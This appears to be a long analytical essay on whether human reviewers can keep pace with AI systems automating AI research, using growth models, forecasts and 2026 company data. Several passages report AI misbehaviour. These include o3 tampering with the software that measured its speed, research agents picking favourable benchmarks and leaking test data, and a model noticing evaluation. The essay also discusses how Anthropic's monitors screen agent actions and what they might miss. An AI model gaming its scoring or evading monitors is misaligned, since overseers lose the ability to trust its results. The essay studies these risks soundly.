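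When Whitfill and Wu then accounted for the growing size of the best models, their conclusion reversed. A chip-hour has become cheaper, but an experiment on a frontier model has become more expensive. Laboratories have responded by spending a larger share of their research budgets on computing power, as they would if those experiments were essential. The data therefore support either conclusion, depending on whether frontier-sized experiments are necessary. The data are also limited, covering only ten years of spending by four companies.

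There may also be ways around the bottleneck. One of Forethought's interviewees pointed out that fine-tuning, which adapts a finished model to a particular purpose, uses little computing power, as does finding better prompts and tools for existing models. Another suggested replacing much of the training data with high-quality writing by AI systems. These methods produce a lot for people to check without many large experiments. A shortage of chips might therefore slow progress more than it slows the growth of the reviewers' workload.

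If Forethought's example is right and the ceiling is about 30, a team of 200 reviewers could read each paper carefully or give it roughly one peer review, but they still couldn't rerun most of the code. Computing power would have to impose a much lower ceiling to make thorough review possible.

### Adding chips and the wider economy

The January 2026 paper by Davidson, Halperin, Houlden and Korinek changes the question from whether software can improve itself to whether the whole economy can. AI systems that design better chips make software research faster, and better software helps to design the next chips. Economic growth also pays for more of both. In the model, growth becomes explosive, meaning that the growth rate itself keeps rising, if

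$$f_Y + f_S r_S + f_H r_H + \frac{f_A r_A}{\alpha} > 1$$

Each $f$ is the share of tasks that AI can do in one part of the economy: producing goods ($Y$), software research ($S$), chip research ($H$) or all other research ($A$). Each $r$ is the returns parameter for one kind of research, estimated at about 1 for software, 5 for chips and 0.32 for research in general. The paper sets $\alpha$, labour's share of output, at 0.6.

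If AI automates only software research, an explosion requires $f_S r_S > 1$, where $f_S$ is the share of that research AI does and $r_S$ measures the returns to it. If $r_S$ is 1.3, AI would have to do 77% of software research to set off an explosion, and if $r_S$ is 0.83, even full automation wouldn't be enough. If AI also automates chip research, the threshold falls to 17% of the tasks in both fields. If AI can do the same share of tasks in every part of the economy, the threshold is 13%.

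The low thresholds come mainly from the value of 5 for chips. Davidson and colleagues based it on the extraordinary progress of the past half-century, and they acknowledge that transistors may be approaching their physical limits. The thresholds also depend on ignoring bottlenecks. In the model, fast progress on some tasks can make up for slow progress on others. If a company requires a person to check every result, faster progress elsewhere can't make up for slow checking, so the thresholds don't apply to that company.

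Explosive growth in this sense can start slowly. Automating 8% of tasks across the economy would double the long-run growth rate, and automating another 5% would make growth explosive. An observer who saw only mild effects from the first 8% could easily underestimate the effect of the next 5%. The January paper doesn't specify how many years this would take.

A later version, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues' *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (2026), includes a simple simulation in which growth becomes infinite within six years if software research is fully automated and 5% of tasks are automated elsewhere. It also finds that bottlenecks don't prevent infinite growth if AI takes over new tasks quickly enough. With software research automated so far ahead of other work, an AI company could run out of reviewers long before the rest of the economy looked unusual.

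### What forecasters thought in 2025

Davidson and Houlden's estimates are all conditional on full automation. In a 2025 pilot survey, METR and the Forecasting Research Institute asked about acceleration both with and without such conditions. The participants were eight people with experience in AI research or in forecasting AI progress, and ten superforecasters, who have excellent records of predicting world events.

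Survey respondents estimated the chance that, in some two-year period before 2029, AI would make as much progress as in the six years from 2018 through 2023. The survey measured progress by effective compute, which combines growth in computing power with improvements in algorithms. If a new model uses twice the computing power of an old one, and its algorithms need half as much computing power for the same performance, effective compute has grown fourfold.

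The median estimate was 20% among the experts and 8% among the superforecasters. Both groups thought a large acceleration in the growth of physical computing power was unlikely. They thought one was more likely in the improvements that companies make to a model after its main training. If computing power kept growing at its usual pace and normally supplied half of progress, software would have to improve five times as fast for overall progress to triple. AI 2027 gives the same fivefold multiplier for the superhuman coder, and at that rate 200 reviewers would have 38 hours for each paper.

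These probabilities look much lower than Forethought's 60%, but they include the chance that AI won't be able to automate research in time. Participants also gave forecasts on the assumption that a panel of experts had agreed that AI could replace human researchers. In that case, the surveyed experts thought a threefold acceleration more likely than not, which is close to Forethought's view. Some superforecasters remained much more sceptical.

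The forecasts changed less under a weaker condition, that AI systems did better than people at open-ended research projects lasting a month. The superforecasters' median rose from 8% to 18%, and the experts' from 20% to 20.5%. METR takes this as a sign that results on month-long projects would settle most of the disagreement between the groups. It could also mean that neither group thought success at such projects would be enough to triple the pace. The condition that AI systems beat people at day-long research tasks made little difference to either group's forecasts, because many participants already expected this by 2027.

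The survey had so few participants that one or two people could shift a median considerably, and answers to some questions differed by several orders of magnitude. METR also suspects that some participants misunderstood what counted as a threefold acceleration. The survey is better evidence of how much informed people disagreed in 2025 than of how likely the acceleration is.

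## Two direct estimates of the gap: tokens and task length

Two papers try to estimate the gap between AI output and human checking without forecasting a progress multiplier. *Automating AI Research Poses Novel Risks* (Lermen, 2026) compares how much automated researchers could write with how much people can read. *The Age of AI Agents Demands A New Scientific Paradigm* (Mo, 2026) extrapolates from the length of the tasks that AI agents can complete. Both arrive at factors in the thousands, but they measure different things, and neither measures how much research people would have to check.

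### A trillion tokens a day

Lermen supposes that a company runs 10,000 agents and that each writes 1,000 tokens a second. In a day they write

$$10^4 \times 10^3 \times 86{,}400 \approx 8.6 \times 10^{11}$$

tokens, or about a trillion. On the human side, 1,000 people read 250 words a minute for 40 hours a week. Averaged over seven days, that comes to

$$\frac{1{,}000 \times 250 \times 60 \times 40}{7} \approx 8.6 \times 10^{7}$$

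words, or about 100 million. He counts a token as a word, so the agents write 10,000 times as much as the people can read. At three quarters of a word per token the ratio would be about 7,600, which doesn't affect his argument.

Ten thousand agents is a modest number. AI 2027 has 200,000 copies at work in March 2027, and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, gives an upper bound of nearly two billion agents that could soon run worldwide on cheap models. Lermen's speed is much less typical. It comes from a demonstration on Nvidia's Blackwell chips, using a model with 400 billion parameters. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) reports that companies were serving their best models at about 30 to 60 tokens a second in the spring. Nvidia describes a benchmark for coding agents with speed targets of 30, 100 and 300 tokens a second.

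A company can run more copies at a lower speed, so the total of ten million tokens a second matters more than the speed or the number of copies. Epoch AI estimates that the 3.4 million Blackwell chips in its count at the end of 2025 could have produced 500 million tokens a second from the open model Kimi K2.6 with long prompts, or 20 billion with short ones. At those rates, ten million tokens a second would take between 1,700 and 69,000 chips. The best closed models are probably larger and would need more chips, but a leading AI company could afford them.

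Companies used far fewer tokens than this in early 2026. Meta's 85,000 employees used 60 trillion tokens in a month, most of them input. Epoch AI converts this to about a million tokens of output per employee per day. A staff of 1,000 at that rate would receive a billion tokens a day, about 12 times what they could read if they did nothing else. Reaching a trillion would take another 860-fold increase. That may happen soon, because Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that spending on coding agents by OpenAI's researchers has recently been doubling about every month, though no company could sustain that growth for long.

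### Changing the inputs

The ratio seems less strange when compared with the same calculation for people. At AI 2027's figure of ten words a second, people think 2.4 times as fast as Lermen assumes they read. Nobody expects 1,000 people to read all the thoughts of 1,000 colleagues, and at these speeds they couldn't.

His agents each write 750 words a second, 75 times the supposed speed of human thought. They outnumber human readers ten to one and work 4.2 times as many hours a week. If a word from an agent is worth as much as a word of human thought, their labour multiplier is 75 × 10 × 4.2, or about 3,150. In AI 2027, a labour multiplier of 900 produces a progress multiplier of only 25. The token count therefore measures labour and greatly overstates how many findings there would be to check.

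People also condense their thoughts before they share them. Someone who spends 960 hours on an 8,000-word paper thinks roughly 35 million words, or about 4,300 for each word in the paper. If AI researchers condensed their work a quarter as much, about one token in a thousand would reach a report. The table shows how this and other changes affect the ratio, again counting a token as a word.

| Inputs | Tokens written for each word people can read |
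|---|---|
| Lermen's: 10,000 agents, 1,000 tokens a second | 10,000 |
| Speeds from AI 2027, 230–430 tokens a second | 2,300–4,300 |
| Speeds and copies from AI 2027, 300,000–600,000 copies | 70,000–260,000 |
| Speeds at which companies served models in 2026, 30–60 | 300–600 |
| Agents idle half the time | 5,000 |
| One token in a thousand reaches a report | 10 |
| Speeds from AI 2027, half idle, one token in a thousand | 1.2–2.2 |

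The share of tokens that reaches a report affects the estimate most. Idle time hardly affects it, and Lermen expects companies to give an idle agent's computing power to other agents. With 10,000 agents at AI 2027's speeds, half of them idle, 1,000 full-time readers could read roughly half or more of the reports.

But reading a report is the shallowest way to check it. On Lermen's inputs, keeping only one token in a thousand would still leave more than 100,000 reports of 8,000 words every day. In that time, a thousand people could read about 10,700 of them, or give about 950 a single six-hour peer review. Rebuilding an experiment from scratch takes at least 200 times as long as reading about it, and perhaps 1,800 times. Checking more deeply can therefore widen the gap by as much as condensing the work into reports narrows it.

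There is also evidence that reports leave out what a checker most needs. Mo cites a study by Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah of two open-source systems that carry out research from start to finish. These systems sometimes chose favourable benchmarks, let test data leak into training, misused metrics, or picked the best of many results after the fact. The researchers found that these failures are easy to miss in the finished paper, and they needed the logs and code to detect them. If that is typical, a company needs people or software to search the other 999 tokens as well.

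### How fast the ratio grows

Lermen assumes that each agent's speed stays fixed and that the number of agents grows with the world's AI computing capacity. Epoch AI estimated that this capacity has grown about 3.3 times a year since 2022, doubling every seven months. At that rate, the ratio grows by a factor of $2^{48/7}$, or about 116, over four years, from 10,000 in September 2026 to more than a million in September 2030.

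Newer data include evidence of both slower and faster growth. In October 2026, Epoch AI reported that the capacity added each quarter had grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024, doubling every nine months, compared with roughly 6 times in 2023. If additions keep growing at 2.5 times a year, growth in total capacity will eventually slow to that rate. In November, however, Epoch AI's *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* (Li, 2026) found that the capacity to run agents had grown much faster than computing power as usually measured.

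The Russian technology site iXBT explains the difference in *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026). The estimate compares all AI chips sold by the second quarter of 2026 with all those sold by a year earlier. Peak speed in 8-bit arithmetic rose 2.6-fold. Epoch AI measures agent capacity by estimating how many requests a chip can serve at once when each has 262,000 tokens of context in memory and adds about 1,000 more. That number depends heavily on memory and on connections between chips, which improved a great deal in the Blackwell generation. Agent capacity rose 4.6-fold (90% range 4.2 to 5.1).

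Lermen counts tokens written by agents, so agent capacity is the better measure for his purpose. The table applies each growth rate to his starting ratio of 10,000.

| What grows | Growth per year | Ratio after four years |
|---|---|---|
| Capacity added each quarter | 2.5× | 390,000 |
| Peak 8-bit computing power | 2.6× | 460,000 |
| Total computing capacity, Lermen's assumption | 3.3× | 1.2 million |
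| Agent capacity | 4.6× | 4.5 million |

The highest rate is unlikely to last four years. A GB300, one of the newest Blackwell chips, has eight times the agent capacity of the older H200, but Li expects only a 2.2-fold gain from the next generation. The chips sold in the second quarter of 2026 added 3.3 times as much agent capacity as those sold a year earlier, the same as Lermen's assumption. The measure is also theoretical, and when Epoch AI tested a GB300 on a real model, it delivered about half the calculated throughput. If software for new chips is generally less mature, the true growth was somewhat lower than 4.6-fold.

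World totals may be a poor guide to any one company. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's computing power grew about fourfold a year in 2024 and 2025, a rate that would take the ratio to 2.6 million. Lermen's projection also leaves out better algorithms, which is why he calls it conservative. He cites an estimate that the computing power needed for a given level of performance halves every eight months. If companies used that entire saving to generate more tokens, the ratio would reach about 75 million by 2030. They would probably use much of it for larger models instead.

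So his growth assumption holds up fairly well, but it matters less than how much people have to read. After four years, the fastest and slowest of the four rates in the table give results that differ by a factor of 12, while condensing the output a thousandfold would offset almost six years of growth at his rate.

### Longer tasks are not more output

Mo starts from METR's finding that AI agents' time horizon, at a 50% success rate, had been doubling every seven months, and every four months in 2024 and 2025. Over five years, those rates give 8.6 and 15 doublings. She rounds the lower figure down to 8, so her factors are

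$$2^{8} = 256 \quad\text{and}\quad 2^{15} = 32{,}768$$

or roughly 250 to 30,000. (Without the rounding, the lower factor would be 380.) If people's capacity to verify stays constant, she argues, the gap between what agents produce and what people can check could grow by this much.

That conclusion treats task length as output. A time horizon describes the longest task an agent can usually finish, not how many tasks a company's agents finish in a month. An agent might go from hour-long tasks to 250-hour tasks and still do the same amount of work each week, in larger pieces. A company that bought twice as many chips could also double its output with no change in the time horizon.

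Longer horizons raise output indirectly by letting agents take over work that people previously had to do. But how much they raise it is uncertain, and nothing suggests that the relationship is one to one.

Mo's factor measures how much work an agent can do between one human check and the next. On her extrapolation, an agent that can do an hour of human work in one go today could do between six weeks and 17 years of it in five years' time. If six weeks of work were split into hour-long tasks, a reviewer would see every intermediate result. Someone reviewing it as a single task may see only the final result, and would have to reconstruct many decisions that nobody watched. This could raise the checking cost, $c$, but having one finished result to judge instead of 250 fragments could lower it. No one seems to have measured which effect is larger.

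Lermen's ratio of 10,000 is the size of the gap at the start, while Mo's estimate is how much the gap grows, so the fact that his number falls within her range doesn't mean the two estimates agree. His ratio would also grow about 380-fold over five years, but only because computing capacity and task length happened to double at the same rate.

### Compressing the output or dividing it into tiers

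Lermen infers that automated overseers will have to summarise the agents' work before people see it, and to compress it more every year. At his starting ratio, an 8,000-word summary would cover 80 million tokens. That is about as much thinking as people do in nearly two six-month projects, by AI 2027's estimate of how fast people think, so the compression is only about twice as strong as in an ordinary paper on one such project. At a ratio of a million, the same summary would cover about 170 projects in fewer than 50 words each. The growth of the ratio is therefore much more worrying than its starting value. AI text may also be more repetitive than human thought, which would make it easier to compress.

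He gives two reasons to doubt the summaries. The first is that they would rely on the agents' written reasoning, which doesn't always reflect how a model reached its answer. AI researchers looking for efficiency might even adopt methods in which models no longer reason in words. The second is that people who watch a competent automated process tend to become complacent and stop double-checking after the first few results turn out right. Repeated false alarms have a similar effect.

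Mo proposes varying the depth of checking instead. Software would check everything for inconsistencies, formatting errors and basic statistical errors. People would inspect random samples and whatever the software flagged, and would fully review only the highest-stakes claims. Agents would have to stop for human review at set points, for example when they move from exploring ideas to testing a hypothesis, or after a certain number of experiments.

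Tiered review can save a lot of time if the software sends the right work to people. If people gave four peer reviews to a tenth of the work and left the rest to software, the average checking effort would fall from 2.5% to 0.25%. The break-even multiplier for 200 reviewers and a staff of 1,000 would then rise from 8 to 80.

Both proposals require people to trust a summary or selection they did not make. Research directors already do this with human staff, and Mo explains why it usually works. Staff who give unreliable accounts lose their reputation, managers can dismiss them for misconduct, and colleagues can question them. An AI agent has no career to lose, and its answers to questions may not describe what it did. She wants automatic logs to replace accountability, but those logs are the same mass of text that people can't read.

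### Can AI reviewers do the reading?

AI systems could read what other AI systems write, and they can handle the volume. A model processes the text it reads in parallel but writes one token at a time, so reading is faster. In Epoch AI's worked example of a rack of chips serving about 870 requests at once, 8,000 tokens of input take about 1 millisecond per request and 1,000 tokens of output take about 1.5 milliseconds, so reading a token takes about a twelfth as long as writing one. The AI reviewers would also need to write out their own reasoning, but a company could still have every token read, and their capacity would grow as the company added chips.

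People would still have to settle disputed verdicts. If AI reviewers dispute a constant share of the work, the number of disputes grows in proportion to output. If output doubled every seven months, AI reviewers that cut the human time per project to a tenth would delay the point at which people fall behind by only 23 months.

The verdicts also need checking. Mo calls this a "recursive trust problem" because if people can't trust AI research until someone verifies it, they can't trust AI verification either, and adding more AI layers only postpones the need for human judgement. Lermen argues that reliable automated oversight requires an aligned overseer, which alignment researchers have not yet worked out how to build. Ding and colleagues report an early example from ChemCrow, a 2023 chemistry agent. When ChemCrow's developers used GPT-4 to evaluate outputs, it could not reliably tell correct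 results from flawed ones. Current models are much better at this, but the size of the improvement still has to be established.

This argument is weaker for some verdicts than for others. If a reviewer reports an error and supplies a test that fails, a person can confirm the error in minutes without trusting the reviewer. Ding and colleagues note that the clearest successes of AI discovery paired the AI with an automatic test of this kind. A verdict that the work contains no errors comes with no such evidence, so a person would have to repeat the review to confirm it. This makes AI reviewers more useful for finding errors than for certifying that there are none, although a company working at high speed mostly needs the latter.

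Errors that writer and reviewer share make a clean verdict worth less. Suppose a fraction $e$ of results are wrong. A share $s$ of these errors are of a kind that every copy of the model misses, and each reviewer independently misses any other error with probability $q$. After $k$ reviews, the fraction of all results that are wrong and still undetected is

$$e\left[s + (1-s)\,q^{k}\right]$$

In an example with invented numbers, 10% of results are wrong and each reviewer misses 10% of the errors it could detect.

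| AI reviewers | No shared errors | 30% of errors shared |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 3.7% |
| 2 | 0.1% | 3.07% |
| 3 | 0.01% | 3.007% |

Each extra reviewer removes nine tenths of the remaining mistakes if the reviewers share no errors, but if they do, the undetected share never falls below 3%, however many copies read the work. The reviewers would also agree almost all the time, which people could easily mistake for a sign that the work is sound. Using models from different developers should reduce $s$, but not to zero if those models learned from much the same data.

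Some errors may not be accidental. Mo describes METR's finding from June 2025 that OpenAI's model o3, when asked to make a program faster, instead tampered with the software that measured its speed. Such cheating was 43 times as common when agents could see how they would be scored. If companies reward automated researchers for passing an AI review, those researchers may learn what the reviewer fails to notice. But when o3 was asked ten times whether its solution was what the user intended, it answered "no" every time. This gives some reason for hope, because it suggests that a model can recognise cheating it would itself commit, at least when asked.

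Reading every token would not reveal everything either. Lermen cites Anthropic's tests of Claude Mythos Preview, in which about 1% of transcripts contained a statement by the model that it might be under evaluation. Probes of its internal activity detected that awareness in 29%, so a reviewer who read only the text would have missed most of these cases.

A laboratory can measure part of the problem by planting known errors in finished work and counting how many its AI reviewers catch. This gives a good estimate of $q$ for the kinds of error people thought to plant, but a much poorer estimate of $s$, because the errors every copy misses may include some the staff have never thought of.

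## What Anthropic and OpenAI reported in 2026

Anthropic and OpenAI have both published figures on how much of their research AI systems now do, so the forecasts can be compared with what has happened. The companies compiled nearly all of these figures themselves, but the newest estimate comes from an outside organization, METR, which studied Anthropic's research from 12 August to 29 October 2026 and published its findings on 5 November.

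### METR's estimate of the speedup

METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at roughly twice its previous pace, according to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026). The baseline runs from March 2024 to October 2025, and *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (Infobae, 2026) gives METR's plausible range as 1.3 to 3 times the baseline pace. METR used data on computing power, staffing and model performance, along with employee surveys and interviews with about 15 employees.

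The main evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores on many benchmarks. Since October 2025 it has risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* Anthropic earlier published a figure of 1.7 with its Haiku 5.5 model. METR's figure is higher because it includes newer models that Anthropic hasn't released. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Zvi Mowshowitz notes that someone who saw only the public models could still argue that there was a single jump when Claude Mythos arrived and that the trend otherwise didn't change.

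The estimate is fragile, because different ways of analysing the benchmarks give values from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other companies' models lowers it to 1.4. Benchmarks also over-represent tasks with clear answers, so scores may be rising faster than the models' usefulness in open-ended research. Progress during the baseline period may have been unusually slow, which would make later progress look fast by comparison.

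METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. It tentatively attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to AI, but thinks other factors mattered more in late 2025. Outsiders can't check this reasoning properly because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR considered most informative. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) explains that Anthropic did so because the evidence might help other developers speed up. METR says that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations anyway.

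If AI caused 80% of a doubling, then AI alone has raised the pace to about 1.8 times the baseline. Even the newest estimate is therefore slightly below a twofold acceleration caused by AI, though its range extends well above that. Anthropic's own statements were lower. According to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026), the company said in its August Risk Report that AI had made its research significantly faster, but probably not twice as fast as it would be without AI. Mowshowitz reports that Anthropic estimated a speedup of at least 1.5 times in the document released with Claude Opus 5.5 in September.

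These numbers don't form a clear trend because they have different baselines. The August statement compares research with AI to research without it, while METR compares the present with a period when Anthropic's staff already had some help from AI, so METR's figure leaves out whatever AI was contributing by 2025.

METR also disagreed with Anthropic about when the acceleration became serious. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the models of 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

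### From a faster pace to a progress multiplier

METR's estimate covers progress from all sources, whereas the progress multiplier, $m$, covers software alone. If software normally supplies half of progress and computing power keeps growing at its usual rate, software would have to improve 2.6 times as fast for total progress to go 1.8 times as fast, since $0.5 + 0.5 \times 2.6 = 1.8$.

The table applies this to METR's central estimate and to both ends of its plausible range, assuming in all three cases that AI accounts for 80% of the acceleration. It uses an illustrative staff of 2,000, of whom 400 review everything, and each paper takes 960 hours of work.

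| Overall pace against the baseline | Pace due to AI | Progress multiplier | Output, researcher-years a month | Hours per paper, 400 reviewing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 | 1.24 | 1.5 | 247 | 130 |
| 2 | 1.8 | 2.6 | 433 | 74 |
| 3 | 2.6 | 4.2 | 700 | 46 |

By this estimate, human reviewers could still keep up with Anthropic's findings in October 2026. Even at a multiplier of 4.2, 400 reviewers would have time to give each paper four peer reviews or rerun its code. They couldn't rebuild most experiments from scratch, but they couldn't have done that for the staff's unaided work either.

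The multiplier may be somewhat higher than the table implies, because the baseline period included AI help and research problems have become harder since then. It would be lower if the benchmarks exaggerate progress.

A multiplier of 2.6 is higher than the AI Futures Model implies. In that model, Kokotajlo's coding uplift of 2 for August gives a multiplier of only 1.1, and even an uplift of 20 gives only 1.6. Either AI already helps a lot with parts of research other than coding, or the model overstates how much a shortage of computing power slows research, or METR's estimate is too high. Both companies' data on what their agents do provide some support for the first explanation.

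In the AI 2027 scenario, the multiplier is 4 in March 2027. If the gain from AI doubled every five months, as Kokotajlo assumes for coding uplift, a multiplier of 2.6 in October would reach 4.2 by March. Mowshowitz says the measured speedup is several months ahead of the scenario. But a single estimate with such a wide range can't establish a growth rate. Also, people at Anthropic were still doing research with AI assistance, whereas in the scenario AI systems have taken over all the coding.

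Employees report much larger gains. In informal Slack polls in October, users of Anthropic's best internal model said on average that it made them about 12 times as productive. A few months earlier, users of Mythos 5 had reported half that. METR treated the polls as very weak evidence because people answered with little thought and because one person's gain doesn't speed up the whole company by the same amount. In May, METR (2026) had also criticised an earlier Anthropic survey for its small sample, coarse questions and framing.

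People may also confuse speed with value. In another survey, by METR (2026), the median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI, but estimated that the value of their work had increased only 1.4 to 2 times. Both answers could be right if AI lets people finish many tasks that weren't worth much. The 12-fold figure could also be accurate for coding even if AI speeds up progress much less. With the AI Futures Model's median settings, 12 times the coding labour gives a progress multiplier of about 1.5.

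### What it means for Claude to "lead" research

Anthropic's R&D Automation Index, a prototype published in September, measures how the company divides AI research between people and Claude. It uses a scale from Epoch AI that runs from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where AI works with no human in the loop. At AL3, AI "collaborates" by doing large parts of a task under close direction. At AL4, it "leads" and can complete most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises.

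Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that Claude led 26% of the work in August, up from less than 1% in February. More than 90% of the work was at AL3 or above, but none had reached AL5, the level at which an AI system would find a problem, solve it and put the solution into use by itself.

Anthropic compiled the index itself from internal work records, including Slack messages. These records may overstate or understate Claude's share of the work. Outsiders may eventually be able to check, since Ghaffary reports in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* that the company plans to give embedded evaluators access comparable to its employees'.

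The 26% is hard to convert into a speedup. If it corresponded to 26% of the time people used to spend on research, and Claude did that part instantly, Amdahl's law would limit the speedup to 1/0.74, or about 1.35. A larger speedup would have to come partly from the work that Claude collaborates on. That agrees with Anthropic's staff, who told METR that research advanced mainly through AI assistance rather than fully autonomous work.

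The rise from 1% to 26% may also make review harder. As with longer tasks, a person who writes only a high-level prompt sees fewer intermediate results, so the effort needed to check the work, $c$, could be rising for a quarter of the research even if the total amount of research hasn't grown much.

The share of code that Claude writes has a similar limitation. In May 2026 Claude wrote more than 80% of the lines that Anthropic merged into its codebase, up from a low single-digit percentage before February 2025. Anthropic's leaders have put the share at 90% or more when they include scripts and experimental code. The 80% figure is conservative because the company can't trace all of Claude's code and other software generated some of the remaining lines.

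The typical engineer at Anthropic was merging eight times as much code as in 2024, so there was more code to review. Claude's high share of the code would not show this by itself, because Claude could have been writing only what people would otherwise have typed. If Claude wrote 80% of the merged code, its portion alone was 6.4 times everything the typical engineer merged in 2024.

### Thirty thousand agents and 433 researcher-years

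In August about 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering at any one time on Anthropic's main internal platform, according to Reuters' *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*. If each agent were worth one person and never stopped, they would supply

$$\frac{30{,}000 \times 4.2}{12} = 10{,}500$$

researcher-years of labour a month. A staff of 2,000 with a multiplier below 2, which is what Anthropic believed it had in August, makes less than 333 researcher-years of progress. METR's central estimate implies 433. The agent count therefore gives a figure 24 to 32 times as high. If the staff were really 10,000, the gap would shrink to about five or six times, but it wouldn't disappear.

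Some of the gap is idle time. Anthropic published a study of its own workforce in October, and Business Today's *Is AI squeezing entry level tech jobs?* reports that agents spent about 80% of their session time waiting for human input. If the 30,000 agents include waiting ones, and all of them wait that much, the labour falls to 2,100 researcher-years a month.

Hours worked are a better measure than the number of agents. At Anthropic, agents' combined hours first exceeded employees' in March 2026. By August, the interactive agents that employees direct worked six times as many hours as the people using them. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), its research organisation used less agent time than human time until June, but by mid-August it used 3.1 eight-hour days of agent work for each day of human work.

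The next table converts each measure into researcher-years for a staff of 2,000, counting an hour of agent work as an hour of human work.

| Measure | Researcher-years a month |
|---|---|
| 30,000 agents that never stop | 10,500 |
| Interactive agents at six times their users' hours (Anthropic) | 1,000 |
| 3.1 agent-workdays for each human workday (OpenAI) | 517 |
| Progress-equivalent output at a multiplier of 2.6 | 433 |
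| Progress-equivalent output at a multiplier of 2 | 333 |
| The staff without AI | 167 |

Anthropic's two measures are more consistent than they look. Suppose 2,000 people have agents that work six hours for every hour their users work, but spend four fifths of each session waiting. About 14,000 sessions would then be open at any moment, and agents that run without a user could account for many of the other 16,000.

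An hour of agent work isn't really equal to an hour of human work. Anthropic describes a routine upgrade that was crashing tens of thousands of training jobs. Claude traced the crashes to an obscure setting in about two hours, which would normally have taken a person two or three days. Other agent hours produce nothing that anyone uses. eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* similarly interprets OpenAI's figure of 3.1 as a measure of how much work the company hands to agents, rather than how many researchers they could replace.

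Agents also do a lot of work that people would never have done. In April, Claude made more than 800 fixes that reduced one class of errors a thousandfold. The engineer in charge estimated that this would have taken a person four years. Without AI, the company would probably have left the errors unfixed and worked on something else, so the project presumably moved AI research forward by much less than four researcher-years.

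The number of agents is a poor guide to how many findings people have to check, though it matters more to a company worried about sabotage. If all 2,000 staff reviewed, they could keep up with 433 researcher-years of work a month if checking took up to 38% of the time needed to do the work. They could keep up with 10,500 only if checking took at most 1.6% of that time, which is less than four peer reviews take.

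### How Anthropic monitors its agents

Mint reports that software screens every action on the platform before an agent carries it out. In August the software analysed more than a billion decisions and blocked about one in 47,000, or more than 21,000 in total. People at Anthropic don't try to watch all this activity. Even at one second per decision, reviewing August's decisions would have taken more than 1,700 people working full time that month.

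A second system examines what agents have already done. Each week it flags about 100,000 transcripts for further automated review, which passes about 50 of the highest-priority ones, or one in 2,000, to people. Ten people could investigate those 50 in a work week even if each transcript took one person a full day.

This keeps the human workload manageable by making $f$, the share of output that people must check, extremely small. Whether that is safe depends on how many serious cases the monitor misses, which can't be determined from the numbers of blocked actions and escalated transcripts. A low blocking rate could mean that the agents behave well or that the monitor often fails to recognise dangerous behaviour. Because the monitor looks for dangerous behaviour, it would presumably also pass an agent that draws the wrong conclusion from an honest experiment.

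### OpenAI's research intern

In September OpenAI announced that it had built an "automated research intern", a goal it had set the previous autumn. It defines this as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still choose the priorities and decide which results to pursue. OpenAI aims to build an automated AI researcher by March 2028, seven months after the superhuman AI researcher arrives in the AI 2027 scenario.

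OpenAI based the claim on its own measurements. It used an AI classifier to judge whether agents had succeeded at tasks that researchers gave them, leaving out cases where the outcome was uncertain. Success rates generally rose between January and July at several levels of difficulty. But someone had to intervene at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours.

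OpenAI counts interventions rather than the time they take, so the figure doesn't directly measure how long checking takes. If each one took 15 minutes, interventions would add at least 2% to the human time for a six-hour task, about as much as four peer reviews add to a paper. That would allow a fairly high multiplier. Following the work closely enough to notice when it needs correcting may take more time than the interventions themselves.

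The agents have also taken on more kinds of work. OpenAI sorted its agents' output using Epoch AI's list of AI research tasks, which runs from deciding what to work on to communicating the results. Writing code was the largest category in January. By August every category had grown, notably technical help and monitoring experiments, though high-level planning remained a tiny share. Some teams that held office hours for researchers with broken experiments saw attendance fall, and one team stopped holding them. This supports the idea that AI now speeds up other parts of research as well as coding.

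The number of experiments per researcher was also the highest since OpenAI began counting in January 2025. The company warns that its computing power had also grown a lot, so the increase was not all due to agents. It also expects overall progress to rise more slowly than these measures, because the tasks that are hardest to automate will take up more of researchers' time.

Anthropic reports a faster improvement on the hardest tasks. Claude succeeded at 76% of the most open-ended tasks in May 2026, up from 26% six months earlier, as judged by another copy of Claude. The failure rate fell from 74% to 24%, or by about a factor of three. If people gave Claude more than three times as many of these tasks over that period, they had more failures to deal with.

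Choosing what to do next remains harder for AI. Anthropic took 129 moments when a researcher had followed an unproductive direction and asked its models what they would have done instead. A judge that knew how the session ended preferred Mythos Preview's suggestion 64% of the time, compared with 51% for the best model of November 2025. Anthropic deliberately chose moments when the researcher had gone wrong, which favours the models. On 127 other moments, when the researcher had chosen well, the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time.

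### Whether review already limits research

Anthropic predicts that once Claude's code is as good as human-written code, people will stop writing code and only review it. If they can't review code as quickly as Claude writes it, human review will become the bottleneck in AI development. According to Anthropic, Claude's code was already roughly as good as human-written code when the company made this prediction, and code review had already begun to delay work. Employees were also coming up with far more ideas and tools than Anthropic could pursue.

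The October study found that in some teams, reading everything Claude produced in interactive sessions could take more than half the working week, as iXBT reports in *Anthropic сократила джуниор-специалистов среди технических сотрудников с 27% до 9%* (2026). Employees said that checking results and coordinating work seriously limited how much more they could use agents. Business Today adds that the share of interactive sessions devoted to setting up, directing and supervising AI systems rose from 10% in autumn 2025 to 22% in spring 2026.

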